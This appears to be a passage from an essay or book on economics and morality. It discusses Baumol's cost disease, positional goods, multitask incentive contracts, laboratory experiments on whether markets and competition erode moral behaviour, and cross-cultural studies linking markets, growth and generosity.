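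A growth-oriented government has a reason to dislike sectors where productivity grows slowly. If people always want craft and manufactured goods in the same proportion, workers must keep moving into craft, and Baumol showed that the growth of total output then falls towards zero. For example, if half the workforce starts in each sector, manufacturing productivity rises by 2% a year and craft productivity stays constant, the economy grows by 1% a year at first. After 35 years it grows by about 0.7%, and two-thirds of workers are in craft. People are still getting the mix of goods they want, but a government that judged itself by the growth rate would think it was failing and might try to push workers back into the factories.

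Baumol and Bowen argued that the performing arts would need substantial government money to flourish. A fixed grant would cover less of the cost each year, so the subsidy would have to keep growing. Subsidies could also preserve work that audiences no longer want. City governments would struggle to pay because most of their services, such as schools and policing, also suffer from the cost disease. Baumol added that harms such as soot and congestion may rise with the square of a city's population, since each resident imposes them on all the others. A city that raises taxes when others don't may drive away the people and firms that pay them.

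### Spending to stay ahead of others

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access or leadership. A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it, but Hirsch used the term more broadly. According to Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, he meant scarce things whose supply can hardly increase, including beautiful landscapes and access to the sea. People who don't care about status can still compete for a limited number of sea views.

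The owner of the plot might spend the £60,000 on an extra storey instead of the façade, because the storey, with its view over the roofs to the valley, would add £70,000 to the sale price. The neighbours then lose their view and add storeys of their own. Everyone has spent £60,000, and nobody sees more of the valley than before. If their incomes double, they can all afford to build higher still. Hirsch found a similar pattern in the suburbs, where families move out to be near the countryside and then a further ring of houses cuts them off from it.

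If property rights or planning rules prevent this crowding, access goes to the highest bidder. If everyone's income then doubles, the same household still gets the house with the view but pays more for it. People may work longer hours to keep up with other bidders, which leaves them less time to make music or visit an elderly relative.

Rivalry can also produce too much beauty. Suppose the façade would also bring the owner status worth £25,000. Together with the £40,000 it adds to the sale price, that makes it worth £65,000 to the owner, who builds it because it costs £60,000. The neighbours still get £50,000 of enjoyment from it, but it makes their own houses look shabby, which they would pay £60,000 to avoid, so they are £10,000 worse off. The façade is therefore worth £55,000 to the owner and neighbours combined, £5,000 less than it costs. Pigou described the same effect among motorists,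 whose pleasure in owning the best car disappears when a better one comes out.

Hirsch's critics thought he took the argument too far. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, disputed the claim that growth only raises the price of scarce positional goods. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepted that some goods are inherently limited but called Hirsch's conclusion needlessly gloomy. Tyssedal notes that the supply of such goods is often only nearly fixed, since a suburb can take a few more houses without losing its character and people can return land to nature. Growth also provides many things that people value regardless of what others have, such as medicines and warm homes.

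A height limit would stop the race to add storeys, but the remaining views would still go to the highest bidders. If the limit reduced the number of homes, it would also raise rents, even for people who never wanted a view. Some economists, including Robert Frank, argue for taxes on consumption to discourage people from spending to outdo one another. A broad consumption tax would also fall on spending meant to please others, such as a façade designed for the neighbours to enjoy.

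### Paying for what can be measured

Even if a council grant persuades the owner to build the façade, the owner still has to get a contractor to do it well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure.

The contractor divides effort between speed, which the owner can check against a calendar, and attention to detail, which is hard to measure. In the simplest version of the model, the contractor enjoys the work up to a point, and so will put in some effort for a fixed fee and divide it as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing early, only effort spent on speed earns extra money, so the contractor puts everything into speed. If a carelessly made façade is worthless, the best contract has no bonus, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom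 think this helps explain why contracts for home improvements rarely reward punctuality. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

A more general version covers less extreme cases. The best bonus on the measured task is proportional to *B*₁ − *kB*₂, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose an extra hour spent on speed is worth £30, an extra hour spent on care is worth £80, and each extra hour on speed takes half an hour from care. Then *B*₁ − *kB*₂ is £30 − £40, or −£10, so a bonus for speed would do harm. If work on one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

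Holmstrom and Milgrom use schools to illustrate the problem. Opponents of basing teachers' pay on test scores argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils test answers to improve her performance rating.

Ministers who are judged on GDP growth may neglect how towns look for a similar reason. The UN expert group's proposed indicators would not change this, because none of them covers the appearance of towns. But the model is about contracts between an employer and a worker, and voters can see a ruined valley without a statistic. The model also leaves out growth, and a richer society may be able to measure more of what it values.

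One remedy is to separate the jobs, so that the owner pays one firm by results to put up the walls and another a fixed fee to carve the façade. A second is to let the contractor own the building and profit from its later value, but that rewards only the qualities buyers will pay for, so the contractor still earns nothing from the neighbours' enjoyment. Fixed pay protects the carving but gives the contractor no reason to work harder than they would willingly. Better measures can help, though a council that scored façades by the area of carving might encourage contractors to carve large areas badly.

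### Kindness that buyers cannot see

Suppose an egg farm could give its hens more room and gentler handling for £60,000 a year. Its customers would pay £40,000 more for eggs they knew came from such hens. Other people in the town, who don't buy the eggs but dislike cruelty, value the change at £50,000. These are the same figures as for the façade, but while a house buyer can see a façade, customers can't tell from an egg how the farmer treated the hen. They have no reason to pay more to a farmer who merely claims to be kind, so the farmer would lose the full £60,000 by treating the hens better.

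Doubling incomes does not help while the hens' treatment stays hidden, because however much more customers would pay for kindness, they cannot tell which farm to pay. A trustworthy label would restore the £40,000 they are willing to pay, and the thresholds from the façade example would then apply. The elasticity would have to exceed about 0.58 if the cost of better treatment stayed the same, or 1.58 if it doubled. The cost would probably rise, because gentle handling takes workers' time, while cages are made in factories.

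Labels have the measurement problem too. An inspector can record the floor space per hen more easily than how gently the workers pick the birds up. If the label depends on floor space, the farmer has a reason to provide it and save money on handling. A separate inspector could watch the workers, but this would cost more, and they might behave differently when watched. A subsidy could pay for the £50,000 of benefit to people who don't buy the eggs and so don't pay for it through the label, but it would be just as hard to check what the subsidy paid for. A law could require better treatment on every farm, though it would also need inspectors and might shift production to countries with weaker rules.

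None of these sums includes the hens' own interests, since the £90,000 is only what people would pay for the hens to be treated better. If the townspeople together valued better treatment at £30,000, an economist using these models would call the cheaper treatment efficient, however much the hens suffered.

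## Laboratory experiments on markets, competition and moral behaviour

The models of the façade and the egg farm treat people's concern for others as fixed and explain why buyers and sellers fail to act on it. Laboratory experiments can test whether trading or competing weakens that concern, or people's willingness to act on it. Experimenters randomly assign volunteers to different rules, such as deciding alone or bargaining with a stranger. If the groups' behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, the rules probably caused the difference.

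### A mouse or ten euros

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best-known of these experiments in Bonn and published it in 2013 as *Morals and Markets*. They offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy, but the laboratories that had bred them no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them, according to the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). If a participant saved a mouse, the experimenters bought and looked after it. Participants saw a video of mice dying from gas, so they knew what they were agreeing to.

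In the individual condition, each of 124 people chose between €10 and a mouse's life. In the bilateral market, a seller entrusted with a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed on a price, the seller received it, the buyer kept the rest and the mouse died. Otherwise, neither got anything and the mouse lived. In the multilateral market, seven buyers and nine sellers could trade with one another, each at most once per round. The traders played ten rounds, and the experimenters carried out the outcome of one round chosen at random.

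Of the people who decided alone, 45.9% accepted the mouse's death for €10. Among sellers, 72.2% in the bilateral market and 75.9% in the multilateral market accepted it for €10 or less. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) noted that sellers in the multilateral market eventually asked only about €5. Draxler's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* (2013) described a check in which the experimenters replaced the mouse with a coupon. Sellers gave up the coupon about as often as people deciding alone did, so the market seemed to affect moral choices specifically.

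Under each set of rules, some people made no deal. According to a passage from the original article on the web page *Markets Tempt*, 22.2% of traders in the bilateral market and 24.1% in the multilateral market never traded. In another version of the individual condition, which offered a list of rising prices, 27.1% refused even €50. Some market traders may have wanted a deal and failed to get one, so the share who refused on principle was probably lower than the share who never traded.

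Falk and Szech treated the private choice as the measure of people's values. If they were right, markets lead people to undervalue a mouse's life by their own standards. They suggested that this happens because traders share the guilt, see others trading too, and concentrate on the bargaining instead of the mouse.

### Was the market responsible?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech had labelled their conditions the wrong way round. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate sees the prices and decides without haggling, as people did in the individual condition. Two people bargaining over €20 are more like a union and an employer negotiating wages. On this reading, people behaved best in the condition that most resembled a market. The objection to the word "market" is fair, but it does not explain why bargaining made people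 more willing to let the mouse die.

Breyer and Weimann also compared the share of mice that died, and found no real difference between the individual condition (45.9%) and the bilateral market (47.7%). Falk and Szech replied that a deal needs two willing people. If 45.9% of people are willing and they meet at random, both are willing in only 0.459 × 0.459, or 21.1%, of pairs, so more than twice as many mice died as would be expected from private choices. But a seller who would settle for €4 can also trade with a buyer who insists on getting €15. Breyer and Weimann were therefore right that 21.1% is too low, though they did not work out the correct figure.

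Their most damaging objection was that the individual and trading conditions differed in several ways at once. People in the individual condition decided once and knew the decision would count. Traders decided ten times, knowing each round had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. They also shared the decision with someone else and could negotiate the price.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir 2020; journal version 2023) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. It replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. To check that people saw this as a moral choice, the researchers first asked 62 students, and 61 thought most others would call it inappropriate to take money instead of the donation.

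In the market conditions, pairs of students in Zurich had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 francs, and any agreement cancelled the donation. In the non-market conditions, one member of each pair decided, for each possible split in whole francs, whether to accept it and lose the donation. The other member had no say but received the rest of the money. Some groups did this once and others ten times. The table shows the share of people willing to lose the donation for 10 francs or less. For those who played ten rounds, this is based on the lowest amount they accepted or asked for.

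| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-market choice | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared the top left figure with the bottom right one, and Bartling and colleagues found almost the same gap between the two. But the market made little difference when the number of rounds was equal. Bartling and colleagues concluded that repetition had caused the erosion, and that neither their own data nor Falk and Szech's supported the claim that markets erode moral values.

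Selfish choices did not become more common from round to round. Part of the effect of repetition comes from judging people by their least generous round, since someone who wavers has ten chances to give in. In the ten-round non-market condition, 41 of the 98 people gave the same answer every time, and 41.5% of them would take 10 francs or less, just like people who chose once. Of the 57 who wavered, 89.5% would take 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 42.1% would in their most generous one.

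The counting rule doesn't explain everything. Using each person's middle answer instead gives 57.1% without a market and 56.6% with one, still well above 41%. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel free to behave worse in another. People may also have been more willing to behave badly in a given round because it was unlikely to count, though the experiment did not test this.

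These results do not rule out a market effect. With about 100 people in each group, the five-point gap between 69.4% and 74.5% is roughly compatible with markets making people anywhere from 7 points less selfish to 17 points more selfish. Bartling and colleagues call the wider question open.

### Falling prices

Falk and Szech also cited as evidence that prices in the multilateral market fell over time. They thought seeing others accept low prices made it more acceptable to do the same. But their market had nine sellers and only seven buyers, and sellers in that position tend to undercut each other whatever they are selling.

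In *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) ran a market experiment with 640 students in Innsbruck. Each market had ten people, with either five buyers and five sellers, four buyers and six sellers, or six buyers and four sellers. A buyer and a seller who made a deal split €21.40. In half of the markets, each deal also cancelled a €21.40 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines.

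With six sellers, the price fell by about 50 cents a round even when trading harmed nobody. It fell only half as fast when each deal cancelled a donation, whereas moral decay would be expected to make it fall faster. With six buyers, the price rose whether or not a donation was at stake. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, it stayed close to an even split.

Moral concern affected how much people traded. When no donation was at stake, traders completed almost every possible deal. When deals cancelled donations, traders completed 67% of possible deals in the markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and 93% in the markets with six buyers. A low price for a mouse's life may therefore reflect an excess of sellers more than a lack of moral concern. For the same reason, low wages in a care home are weak evidence that the public cares little about the residents.

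Sutter and colleagues think trade fell furthest in the balanced markets because each refusal mattered more there. If there are five sellers and five buyers and one seller refuses to trade, one of the five deals is lost. If there are six sellers and only four buyers and one seller refuses on principle, the other five can still make all four deals, so the seller who refuses gives up the money without saving a donation.

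### "Someone else will do it"

People often excuse a harmful act by saying that someone else would do it anyway, which economists call the replacement logic. An airline passenger might think that if she gives up a cheap seat, somebody else will take it and the plane will pollute just as much. In Falk and Szech's bilateral market this excuse was false, because a seller who refused to trade saved the mouse. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman created markets in which it could be true in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024).

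Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every unit traded cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The profit a buyer and seller could share started at €3.80 a unit and fell in steps to €0.20. In one version, each person could trade one unit, so at most five units could change hands. In another, each could trade three, for a maximum of fifteen. In the last version, the maximum was still fifteen, but anyone could trade any number of them, so the others could make up for anybody who refused.

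| Limit on each trader | Share of possible units traded | Traders who tried to trade for a shared profit of €0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units | 78.3% | 32% |
| No individual limit | 99% | 83% |

Without individual limits, people traded as if the donations were worth nothing to them. The last three units brought the traders €0.60 in total and cost UNICEF €4.50. Yet when the same people decided privately, only 9% would cancel a donation for €0.20 each.

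A few callous people could have made most of these trades, which would fit Ruskin's view that markets reward the insensitive. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people who had all placed a middling value on the donations, and told them so. These groups still traded 99.8% of the units. In the original unlimited markets, 72% of the people who valued the donations more than most in their group also tried to make the least profitable trades.

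In a further test, just before the thirteenth unit, some traders were told that most people in an earlier session had tried to trade at that point, and others that nobody had. Among traders whose turn it was to move first, about 70% of those told that most had tried made an offer, compared with 44% of those told that nobody had. This fits replacement reasoning, although traders may also have taken the information as a hint about what was acceptable. Ziegler and colleagues also asked traders in two ways whether their own choice would make a difference. The answers did not correlate, so it is unclear how carefully people thought about this.

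Traders behaved worse, but their moral standards did not fall. In every version of the market, people on average rated cancelling a donation for €1 as at least somewhat inappropriate, and they were no more lenient after trading without limits. One participant wrote afterwards that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow".

The experiment also reopened the dispute about simpler markets. Ziegler and colleagues had a comparison group make private choices as many times as the traders traded. Over four rounds, 59% of this group cancelled a donation at least once for €1.50 or less, compared with about 89% of people who could trade one unit. Repetition can't explain this gap, though the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. The result may differ from the Zurich one because taking the money in Zurich's private choice also paid a partner, which gave people a kinder reason to take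 it, while in this experiment it paid only the person choosing. The evidence that simple bargaining makes people less moral is therefore mixed, but making each person's refusal pointless had a large effect.

This effect could lead a society to neglect things its members value. A builder who would rather leave a valley alone may still bid for the road contract, expecting a rival to build the road anyway. If every builder thinks this way, the road gets built even though none of them wanted to destroy the valley. Appeals to conscience would achieve little, because each builder could agree with them and still bid.

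Ziegler and colleagues suggest limiting how much each trader can do, or taxing the harm. They doubt that removing the worst offenders, such as the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, would help, because other firms could take their place. They also warn that an overall quota with tradable permits could weaken moral restraint, because somebody else would use any permit that a conscientious firm gave up. The quota would still limit the total harm, which moral restraint did not do in the unlimited market. People may not always excuse a harmful act on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir in which people did not use this excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act.

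### Forty-five experiments on competition

The disagreements over the mouse experiment show how much a result can depend on details of the design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence directly in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one group that competed and one that did not. They received 95 designs and picked 50 at random, and 45 teams delivered working software. In January 2022 Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

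The designs varied widely, and many involved no buying or selling. In one experiment, participants solved number puzzles and reported their own scores for £0.10 a puzzle. Those in the competitive group also earned a £0.70 bonus for reporting more than a rival. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another, people moved sliders on a screen, with a £10 prize for the best of 25 in the competitive group. They then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. A third team awarded symbolic medals and then let people raise or lower the earnings of others in their group at a small cost to themselves.

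To compare exaggerated scores with charitable gifts, researchers convert both into an effect size. The usual measure, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. If people who have not competed give 20p on average, people who have competed give 18.5p, and the standard deviation is 15p, then *d* is −1.5/15, or −0.1. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

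Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, with a *d* of −0.086 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. If individual behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person who has not competed will behave more morally than one who has competed about 52 times out of 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Huber and colleagues fixed their methods in advance and counted every experiment, so journals' preference for striking results did not bias the average.

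Even this figure may be slightly too high. In four designs, the two groups had noticeably different dropout rates, which can distort a comparison. The estimate for the other 41 designs was −0.066. The teams also rated one another's designs, and only the lower-rated half showed any real sign of an effect when analysed separately, although ratings did not predict results across the full set.

Results differed across designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the true effect across designs was 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten designs. A single new experiment of this size could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. One experiment, whether it uses mice or leprosy patients, therefore provides little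 evidence about competition in general.

Huber and colleagues could explain only about 6% of the variation by what each team measured, whether winners earned money, and whether behaving badly helped people win. The last of these still matters for interpreting the results. In the puzzle experiment, competition raised the reward for lying, so people might lie more without caring any less about honesty. In the charity experiment, the contest was over before people decided what to give, so a fall in giving would be better evidence that competing had changed their attitude.

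One team thought that losing might matter more than competing. In Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, a team member explained that participants played a number-guessing game against another person and then a separate game that measured honesty. Competition had an overall effect of about −0.1, which could have been chance. When the team separated winners from losers, only the losers had become more dishonest (*d* = −0.34). The team found this pattern while exploring the data and described it as "yet to be replicated". Such patterns often disappear when researchers test them again. If this one held up, the moral effect of a growing economy might depend on how many people feel they are losing.

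### Minutes in a laboratory and decades of growth

Sessions in the Zurich and Amsterdam experiments lasted one to two hours and involved small sums. Nobody's standard of living rose, so none of these experiments tested the effects of growth. They measured harm, honesty and generosity, and did not ask people to give up a view or a beautiful building. *Morals and Markets*, a critique in the journal *Libertarian Papers* that shares its title with the mouse study, goes further and argues that laboratories can hardly simulate markets or measure moral erosion at all. That seems too strong for experiments on replacement reasoning, because an experimenter can control whether one person's refusal makes a difference. The objection is stronger against claims about character.

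There is a little evidence on whether the effects outlast the trading. In a 2022 version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues measured how much people privately valued a €1.50 donation before and after the main part of the session. The value fell by 6.5 cents among people who had only made private choices, by 9.5 cents after trading single units, and by about 20 cents after trading several. The fall was about the same whether or not there was a limit on each trader, so replacement reasoning does not seem to explain it. The researchers did not check whether the fall lasted until the next day.

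People who had traded several units also underestimated how much others cared about the donations. They had watched other people trade and concluded that those people were more selfish than they really were. If people make the same mistake outside the laboratory, they might give up on protecting a valley because they wrongly believe their neighbours don't care about it.

The experiments are also poorly suited to detecting the trust that Hirschman expected repeated dealings to build. Bartling and colleagues matched students with a new partner each round, and Ziegler and colleagues kept their traders anonymous, so nobody could gain or lose a good reputation.

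A lifetime of buying and selling could also have changed participants' morals before they arrived at the laboratory. If it had made everyone more selfish, comparing traders with people who decided alone would not reveal that effect. Researchers therefore need to compare people whose lifetime exposure to markets differs. Bartling and colleagues point to cross-cultural studies in which concern for fairness is greater where people depend more on markets.

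## Comparing societies: wealth, markets and concern for others

Researchers who compare people with different lifelong experience of trade have to work out whether trade or something else explains the differences between them. McRorie (2026), in *Markets and Moral Formation*, criticizes arguments about how markets shape character for relying on anecdotes and contestable philosophy. There are now a fair number of field studies, but Wright (2018), in *Is Commerce Good for the Soul?*, a review sympathetic to markets, concedes that most of them show only a correlation.

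### Sharing with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In the late 1990s a team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich began running the game in fifteen small-scale societies. Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter of the money on average, while whale hunters from Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more, but also where they had to cooperate outside the family to get food. The Lamalera hunt in large crews and divide each whale by strict rules, so people can evidently learn to share without much market trade.

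In 2010, Henrich and colleagues published a second round of results, from about 2,100 people in fifteen populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and a town in Missouri. They measured a household's dependence on markets by the share of its calories that it bought. In one game, a player chose how to divide about a day's wage with an anonymous stranger, who had no say in the split. Players gave more in populations that bought more of their food, even after the researchers allowed for household income and wealth. Followers of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity also tended to give more. Players in a society with both features would be expected to give roughly 20 percentage points more of the money than players in a society with neither.

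Henrich argues that efficient markets need trust and fairness between strangers who may never meet again, which the customs governing kin and neighbours do not supply. This helps explain why the Hadza gave strangers little in the games but share meat widely in their camps. The games measured how they treat someone outside the circle in which they normally share, so their low offers don't mean they are selfish. The results also leave open whether markets or fairness came first, since traders may prefer to do business where people already deal fairly.

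### The folktales of 943 societies

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies, using the folklorist Yuri Berezkin's record of which of 2,564 motifs appeared in each society's stories. Enke scored a society's exposure to markets by how many of 30 concepts, such as trade, money and profit, appeared in its stories. Morality was scored in a similar way, with a society counted as more "universalist" if its stories dwelt on justice, fairness and tolerance more than on family, homeland and obedience.

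Societies with a market score one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism, 0.41 higher on trust and 0.29 higher on helping and sharing. These links held when Enke compared only societies less than 100 kilometres apart. But the market score accounts for only about 3% to 14% of the variation in the moral scores that remains after basic controls.

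To deal with reverse causation, Enke used two conditions that encourage trade and that a society's morals probably did not determine: how close it was to ancient trade routes, and how varied the local vegetation was. People who live between forest and grassland have more to exchange than people surrounded by only one of them. The part of market exposure that these conditions predict mostly predicted morality too, except that the estimate for trust became too imprecise to distinguish from zero when he compared societies within the same modern country.

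For universalism, this method gave estimates three to four times as large as the simple comparison. Errors in the market score could explain the difference, because they would weaken the simple correlation. But trade routes may also have affected morals in other ways, such as by bringing missionaries and storytellers. Enke acknowledges that his causal interpretation fails if the routes influenced morality other than through markets. His word counts also ignore context, so a story about a merchant who cheats a trusting widow would raise the scores for both markets and trust.

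A society can raise its universalism score by telling fewer stories about family loyalty, so a higher score is not purely a moral gain. In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke gives looser kinship ties as another source of universalist values. Someone who thinks compassion should start with family could see the same data as a loss. Incomes in these societies also barely rose from one century to the next, so their stories provide evidence about trade but hardly any about growth.

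### Cattle markets in Ethiopia

*Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2024) studies the Arsi Oromo of Ethiopia, whose distance from a market is almost random. In the late nineteenth century Menelik, soon to be emperor, conquered the Arsi and built military camps in their homeland on ground that was easy to defend. Markets grew up to serve the soldiers and their families, and outlasted the camps. The Arsi mostly stayed on ancestral land, so some live an hour's walk from a market and others five hours, for reasons unconnected with how cooperative they are.

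Rustagi compared members of the same clan who use the same market but live at different distances from it. In his main test, two anonymous players each received 6 Ethiopian birr and could put any of it into a shared pot. He multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally, so for each birr contributed, a player lost a quarter of a birr and the partner gained three-quarters. If both gave everything, each received 9 birr. Players stated how much they would give for every amount the partner might give. Those who always gave more when the partner did scored 1, and those who never gave anything scored 0.

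Rustagi also recorded how much time people spent patrolling the forest their settlement manages in common, and how many months a year its rules kept livestock out.

| Measure | Average | Change for each extra 1.1 hours' walk |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to match a partner's giving | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Hours a month spent on forest patrol | 28 | −6 |
| Months a year when grazing is banned | 1.5 | −0.8 |

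Rustagi traces these differences to the difficulty of judging a cow. A seller may know that an animal is sick when the buyer can't tell, and there is no vet or court to settle the matter. Far from a market, people sell to neighbours and stay honest to protect their reputations. Near one, they sell to strangers in a crowd of thousands. When Rustagi asked villagers whether a cheated buyer should find the seller and get his money back, some laughed. Trade there depends on people being willing to deal honestly when they could get away with cheating. Buyers have some protection, since the Oromo announce their clan when they meet and traders can punish a cheat's whole clan.

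Among the Arsi, contrary to what Hirschman expected, repeated dealing seems to have made civic values less necessary, and the impersonal market strengthened them.

The study also separates the effects of markets from those of prosperity, which few other studies do. The area has other markets that mainly sell goods whose quality buyers can check. People who lived near those were also more prosperous, but they were no more cooperative than people who lived further away. Prosperity here meant a little more money among herders without electricity or paved roads, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a country becomes as rich as Denmark. Rustagi also measured cooperation among people who can return the favour. He notes that economists study the effects of markets on third parties, such as animals and child labourers, in a separate literature.

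### Countries with more and less economic freedom

Callais, Harris and Borchard (2022), in *The moral costs of markets*, tested whether markets make countries less moral. They tracked the same societies over time and also matched societies that were similar except in how far they relied on markets. The more market-oriented societies had higher trust and a greater aversion to unethical behaviour. Becoming more market-oriented did not significantly reduce moral values. This second result is better evidence about cause and effect. It counts against the idea that markets corrupt people, but it doesn't show that markets improve them. Some of the advantage of market societies may have existed before the markets.

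Virgil Storr and Ginny Choi draw a more favourable conclusion in their book *Do Markets Corrupt Our Morals?*, and they returned to the evidence in a 2023 review article. In the podcast episode *Do Markets Make Us Worse*, Choi called markets "morally enriching". A response to the book, *Do markets corrupt our morals compared to what?*, considers critics who would rather compare markets with a future communism than with any existing society. A less utopian critic could also object to comparing existing societies, because many of the countries that rely least on markets are poor, badly governed or at war. Their low trust is weak evidence of what would happen if Sweden, for example, took its care homes out of the market.

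Indexes of economic freedom make this worse, because they usually count honest courts as well as free trade. Berggren and Nilsson (2020), in *Economic Freedom as a Driver of Trust and Tolerance*, found that economic freedom raised trust and tolerance overall, but that better legal systems reduced antisemitism while greater openness to trade increased it. Other researchers using similar surveys have found almost no link between economic freedom and trust outside Western countries.

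These indexes don't measure how much a society wants to grow. China spent decades pursuing growth with a heavily controlled economy, while Switzerland scores near the top for economic freedom and grows slowly. *Economic Freedom and Materialism* comes closer to the critics' worry by examining how much people care about money and possessions. It finds that people are less materialistic in countries with freer markets, the opposite of what Kennedy's complaint would suggest. But people in those countries are usually richer, and may care less about money because they already have it.

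One experiment suggests that competition might affect people's moral judgments differently in rich and poor countries. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and morality*, paid 180 online workers in several countries to transcribe text, either for their own accuracy or in a contest with other workers. They then asked the workers whether it would be right to kill one person to save five. Competing made people in poorer countries more likely to say no, and people in richer countries less likely to. Splitting 180 people by pay scheme, country and version of the question left very few in each group, so the difference between rich and poor countries could easily be chance. It is also unclear which answer is kinder.

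### Do rising incomes make people more tolerant?

Benjamin Friedman's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) argues that people judge how they are doing against two standards, their own past and the people around them. When incomes are rising, most people can feel that they are doing better than before, so they mind less if others catch up. When incomes stagnate, people can get ahead only by keeping others behind. On this theory, a rich country that stops growing is in moral danger even if everyone remains comfortable.

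Much of Friedman's evidence comes from American history. Hard times in the 1880s and early 1890s preceded the spread of segregation laws across the South. Incomes rose quickly for a generation after 1945, and in the mid-1960s Congress outlawed racial discrimination, opened immigration to people from outside Europe and created public health insurance for the old and the poor. Growth in ordinary incomes slowed after 1973, and in 1994 Californians voted to deny most public services to illegal immigrants. Friedman finds similar patterns in Britain and France, and in Germany, where economic collapse helped bring the Nazis to power.

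Friedman himself discusses the largest exception to his theory. In the Great Depression, the worst slump in American history, the United States introduced state pensions and unemployment insurance. He suggests that the slump hit so many people that they felt they were in it together. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if small slumps can make people care less about others and a huge one can make them care more.

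Other cases count against it because persecution or intolerance accompanied growth. The German economy recovered rapidly after 1933 while the persecution of Jews grew steadily worse. The Ku Klux Klan had millions of members in the mid-1920s, a prosperous decade for most Americans outside farming. Chinese incomes have multiplied since 1978 and people there have far more freedom in their private lives, but the state has also interned very large numbers of Uyghurs. The evidence from Japan is mixed. It grew slowly for three decades without a large anti-immigrant party, but in 2025 Sanseito, which campaigned on "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house.

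A pattern is easy to find when there are so few episodes and historians choose where each one begins. The civil rights laws also owed a great deal to two decades of organising and to court rulings. Tolerance could also contribute to growth, because a country that stops shutting people out of schools and professions has more talent to draw on and may grow faster. Even if Friedman is right, his argument favours achieving growth and doesn't particularly support making it the leading goal. On his account, a government that puts growth first but fails to achieve it would see resentment rather than tolerance.

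### Do richer people give less?

Ruskin thought that the merciful stay poor. In 2010 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues appeared to confirm this with four studies in which lower-class people were more generous and helpful than higher-class people. They argued that people with little money have to rely on one another and so pay more attention to others' needs.

Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*, pointed out that those four studies each had 81 to 155 participants. They ran eight analyses on large national and international surveys, some with more than 30,000 people. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer, and gave a larger share of their income. They were also more trusting and trustworthy in a game with a stranger. Korndörfer and colleagues found no negative effect of class under any condition.

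They also explained a statistic that often appears in newspapers. Among American households that gave to charity in 2007, those in the lowest income group gave 4.3% of their income and those in the highest gave 2.1%. These figures leave out households that gave nothing, which are more common among the poor. If, for example, 30% of poor households and 80% of rich ones gave, the averages across all households would be 1.3% and 1.7%.

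It is hard to compare the generosity of rich and poor people because surveys rely on people's own reports, and giving away £10 is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided the first problem and reduced the second by delivering misaddressed letters to 360 homes in a Dutch city. Each see-through envelope held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, with either a banknote or a card that only the grandson could cash. The rich households had average wealth of about €2.5 million and the poor ones about €27,000. Rich households sent on 81% of the letters and poor households 38%. The gap was wide even for letters containing the card.

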